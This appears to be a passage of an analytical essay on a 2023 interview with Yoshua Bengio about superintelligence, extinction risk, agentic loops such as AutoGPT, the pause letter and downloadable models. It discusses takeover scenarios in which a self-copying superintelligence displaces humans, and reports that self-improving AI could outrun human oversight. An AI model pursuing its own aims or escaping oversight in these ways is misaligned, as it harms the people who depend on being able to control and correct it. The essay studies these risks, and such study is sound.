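The company heads whose sincerity Deckmyn asked about were warning that people might lose control of AI and that humanity might not survive it. Extinction doesn't come up in Deckmyn's interview with De Journalist, where he expressed general optimism about technology and fright at the pace of AI. These views are compatible, since he was optimistic about the outcome but frightened by the speed, which left publishers little time to decide anything.

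His interviewers asked whether he was underestimating the dangers, but the danger they named was unreliable information. Deckmyn listed errors and invented facts, hackers and troll farms, and faked images. As practical remedies, he proposed more caution with the information in circulation and investment in protective technology. Every danger on his list involves either a person misusing a tool or a tool giving a wrong answer. None requires a system with aims of its own, so a reader could accept the whole list and still find the talk of extinction either absurd or entirely justified.

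Some critics argue that a focus on AI's hypothetical risks distracts from the harm it actually causes. Walraven (2026) makes this argument in *Doomerism does not dominate the AI debate by coincidence*, an analysis for the Flemish news site Apache. "Doomerism" is a mocking name for the expectation of catastrophe. Deckmyn listed present or near harms but never contrasted them with distant ones, so it would be wrong to count him among these critics. No known article of his establishes his position on the pause letter, the extinction statement, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, or later ones.

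### Superintelligence and its date

Bengio had worried about AI for years before Deckmyn interviewed him. In 2017 he helped initiate the Montreal Declaration, which called for more ethical AI. Soon afterwards, large companies such as Facebook and Google began competing to buy AI start-ups, and he concluded that researchers had to think about how the technology would be used. Deckmyn wrote that by the summer of 2023 Bengio was downright afraid.

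He was most concerned about the uncertainty and scale of the damage if people build machines smarter than themselves. He mentioned misuse separately and thought either could be catastrophic.

Bengio explained how this could end in extinction by comparing people to the species they have wiped out. He said humans had caused the extinction of about a thousand species in the last few centuries without wanting them dead, because the animals stood between people and more land or money. A superintelligence, an AI system that surpasses human beings in intellectual ability, wouldn't have to hate people either. It would also be practically immortal, because it could copy its program and its current state. Bengio added that species usually died out because a smarter one came along. That is inaccurate, but his argument depends only on the human case. A bigger gap is that people were pursuing land and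 money, so the comparison holds only if a superintelligence would also be pursuing something.

Deckmyn's first objection was that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Bengio and Hinton, thought it was pointless to worry about superintelligence now because it was still far off. Bengio didn't think that was LeCun's view. As he understood it, LeCun agreed that the current path would lead to machines smarter than people in less than a century, though perhaps somewhat later than Bengio expected. Bengio said LeCun was unworried because he thought people would be able to solve the problem when it arose. "And you don't think so?" Deckmyn asked. Bengio replied that so much was at stake that people should be as careful as possible.

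This correction changes the argument, because the date now matters less than the time needed to prepare. If it takes ten years to learn how to make such a machine safe and the machine arrives in five, even starting now is too late unless development slows down. If it arrives in fifteen, starting now leaves enough time, but waiting ten years does not. The best objection is that nobody can make a machine safe without knowing what it will look like. Bengio said that he and others had used this excuse for years, although the dangers were already known. He regretted it, and suspected that people find it psychologically hard to see something so contrary to the goal they are working towards. In 2023 he thought the excuse no longer held, because the problem was right in front of him. His view is convincing if superintelligence develops from language models, but less so if it needs a very different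 design.

Deckmyn later returned to the date and asked whether Bengio now believed superintelligence could exist in ten years. Bengio said he did, as did many of his colleagues. Deckmyn objected that other researchers saw too many unsolved problems and expected it to take much longer. "Absolutely," said Bengio, adding that a year earlier he would have said 20 to 100 years himself. His estimate was now 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043.

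The two ranges have only one number in common, so in a year Bengio had given up almost all of his earlier range. He changed his estimate because of how well the models had coped with unfamiliar questions. He also thought that researchers broadly understood what was still missing and might solve all the problems in three to five years. Something fundamental might be missing that nobody had noticed yet, and he would have welcomed that because it would give people more time to adapt. He offered no calculation, and an estimate that moves this far in a year can't have had a very firm basis, which is a reason to be wary of both the old range and the new one.

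Deckmyn then asked whether it would be better never to reach superintelligence. Bengio wouldn't go that far. He said a safe superintelligence could help with disease, climate change and poverty, but nobody knew how to build one, so he wanted to go slowly.

### Agency and AutoGPT

Bengio thought that making systems like GPT-4 safe mainly required changing how developers train them. In a World Economic Forum podcast, he compared an AI that learns from experience to a tiger cub, because nobody knows whether it will grow up friendly or dangerous. He told Deckmyn that one solution was to guarantee that the systems have no agency, which the newspaper explained as the capacity to take the initiative. They would have no notion of a goal or plan of their own, and would only try to understand how the world works and use that knowledge to help people answer questions.

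Deckmyn told Bengio that GPT-4 seemed to have no agency, since it only answered questions, but that AutoGPT had then turned ChatGPT into a kind of autonomous assistant. Deckmyn asked whether this was what Bengio meant by agency, and Bengio said it was.

AutoGPT was a free program that put a language model in a loop. The user typed in a goal, and the program prompted the model for a next step, carried it out (by searching the web, for example), gave the model the result and prompted it again. Bengio explained why it is so easy to turn an oracle, a system that only answers questions, into an agent. An agent only needs to identify which of its possible actions will help it reach its goal, and then take it. If an oracle can estimate P(G | a), the probability of reaching goal G after action a, a simple program can get this estimate for every available action and carry out the one with the highest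 probability. The oracle needs no goal of its own, because the user supplies the goal and the program carries out the actions.

This is a serious difficulty for Bengio's proposal, even though Deckmyn presented it as a request for a definition. Training a system without goals may prevent it from developing aims that nobody gave it, but it doesn't prevent a person from giving it bad ones. Bengio had already conceded part of this when he said that anyone who knows how to build safe AI also knows how to build dangerous AI, and that preventing that is a political question.

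Deckmyn asked Bengio whether AutoGPT was dangerous. Bengio said it wasn't in its current form, because nobody had put much work into it and ChatGPT wasn't clever enough. He said it could become dangerous with a model one step better than GPT-4, "GPT-5 or something".

By late 2026, AI is well past that step, and progress looks closer to the short end of Bengio's range. According to Business AM's *OpenAI lanceert Astra en ziet model als nieuwe stap richting AGI* (2026), OpenAI's Greg Brockman believes that the company's Astra model marks the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability across most intellectual work. Business AM's *Anthropic waarschuwt voor AI die steeds meer aan zijn eigen opvolger kan* (2026) reports that Claude does more than a quarter of the research and development at its maker, Anthropic, and that the company warns that self-improving AI could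 outrun human oversight. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he had expected AI to become better at acting as an agent, and that the progress had been exponential. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed his safer alternative, a "Scientist AI", which is still at the research stage. In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it. The design assumes that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring one outcome to another. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presented a mathematical safety case for a system that makes honest predictions and pursues no goals of its own. As with AutoGPT, though, a person could still put an honest predictor in a loop. Bengio accepts that even a safe method could be misused, so LawZero also has a board of prominent people to help with difficult decisions.

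### The pause letter and downloadable models

Deckmyn reminded Bengio that he had signed the pause letter and asked whether a six-month pause would help. Bengio said it would, but that the pause wasn't going to happen and he had known this before the letter was published. He still thought the letter had achieved something impressive because it had started the discussion.

Bengio, one of the letter's best-known supporters, was surprisingly frank that he had signed it without expecting any laboratory to stop. Asking for something he expected to be refused wasn't dishonest, but it makes the letter more a warning than a plan. Deckmyn didn't press him on this and asked what should happen now. Bengio cited Hinton's advice to spend as much on safety and on protecting the public as on improving the algorithms. He said AI researchers couldn't do that alone and would need lawyers, ethicists and specialists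 in cybersecurity and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

Later in the interview, Bengio said that slowing down is hard because if he or a few countries did so, people in other countries would carry on. He agreed with LeCun that people would probably need some AI systems to help protect them against others that had run out of control. He compared this to nuclear weapons, which are dangerous but which a country needs if someone else is going to build them. The comparison fits poorly with the letter, since a country that reasons this way has a motive to build faster. Bengio's proposed solution was international agreements.

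Deckmyn's last question was whether governments still had time to take such measures, when open-source versions already existed that anyone could download and modify. He suggested that nobody could stop that any more. A developer who releases a model in this way publishes its parameters and can't take them back. Users can then run the model on their own computers, retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse, and pass it on.

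Bengio replied that the current systems were still too stupid to be really dangerous, although people could use them for disinformation. He said the great dangers were some years away, so it wasn't too late, but governments would have to legislate much faster than they had on climate change.

That answers the question only for the models of 2023. If developers keep publishing better models, one of them will eventually be clever enough to be dangerous, and it will be just as impossible to recall. Bengio's answer therefore works only if governments or developers stop such models from being published in time. According to Business AM's *DeepSeek lanceert AI-agent die programmeertaken zelfstandig kan uitvoeren* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-source agent in November 2026 that programs with minimal human guidance. Open releases now include agents, and Deckmyn had asked about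 both. Bengio has kept working on the problem, and the research organisation FAR.AI's page *Yoshua Bengio* lists a September 2025 paper that sets out 16 technical challenges in managing the risks of downloadable models, from their training data to monitoring them after release.

The European Union has legislated since the interview, but the United States has taken a different approach. President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is supposed to put competitive innovation ahead of restrictive oversight, according to Business AM's *Trump richt ‘Super Intelligence Force’ op om de AI-wedloop te leiden* (2026). Trump also reached an agreement on superintelligence with AI and technology leaders in September 2026, which Walraven notes was little more than 300 words long.

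### What the questions say about Deckmyn

Deckmyn's questions to Bengio make more sense as an interviewer's tests of each answer than as signs of scepticism. He kept confronting Bengio with people who were less worried, such as researchers who thought the danger was far away when Bengio said it was near. But when Bengio put his hopes in regulation, Deckmyn suggested that it was already too late to stop the models from spreading. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far away has little reason to fear that governments have already missed their chance to control it.

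Deckmyn also attributed the reassuring objections to others, first to LeCun and then to unnamed researchers. He came closest to objecting himself in a sentence between the questions, where he wrote that current language models still face quite a few technical obstacles. Bengio thought so too, and Deckmyn did not estimate how quickly researchers would remove these obstacles.

The choice of Bengio to open the Zieners series is slightly better evidence, though mainly of the newspaper's views. The series promised readers guidance on radical changes in the world. By starting with Bengio, De Standaard treated AI as one of those changes and his fears as worth a long Saturday interview. It would hardly have called him a seer if it considered him a crank. But Bengio was an obvious guest that summer, as a Turing Award winner and, according to the article, the most cited scientist in the world the year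 before. The next guest was Vinciane Despret, a philosopher of science, so the series was not a campaign about AI. It isn't known whether Deckmyn or an editor chose Bengio, and either could have found him worth hearing without sharing his forecast.
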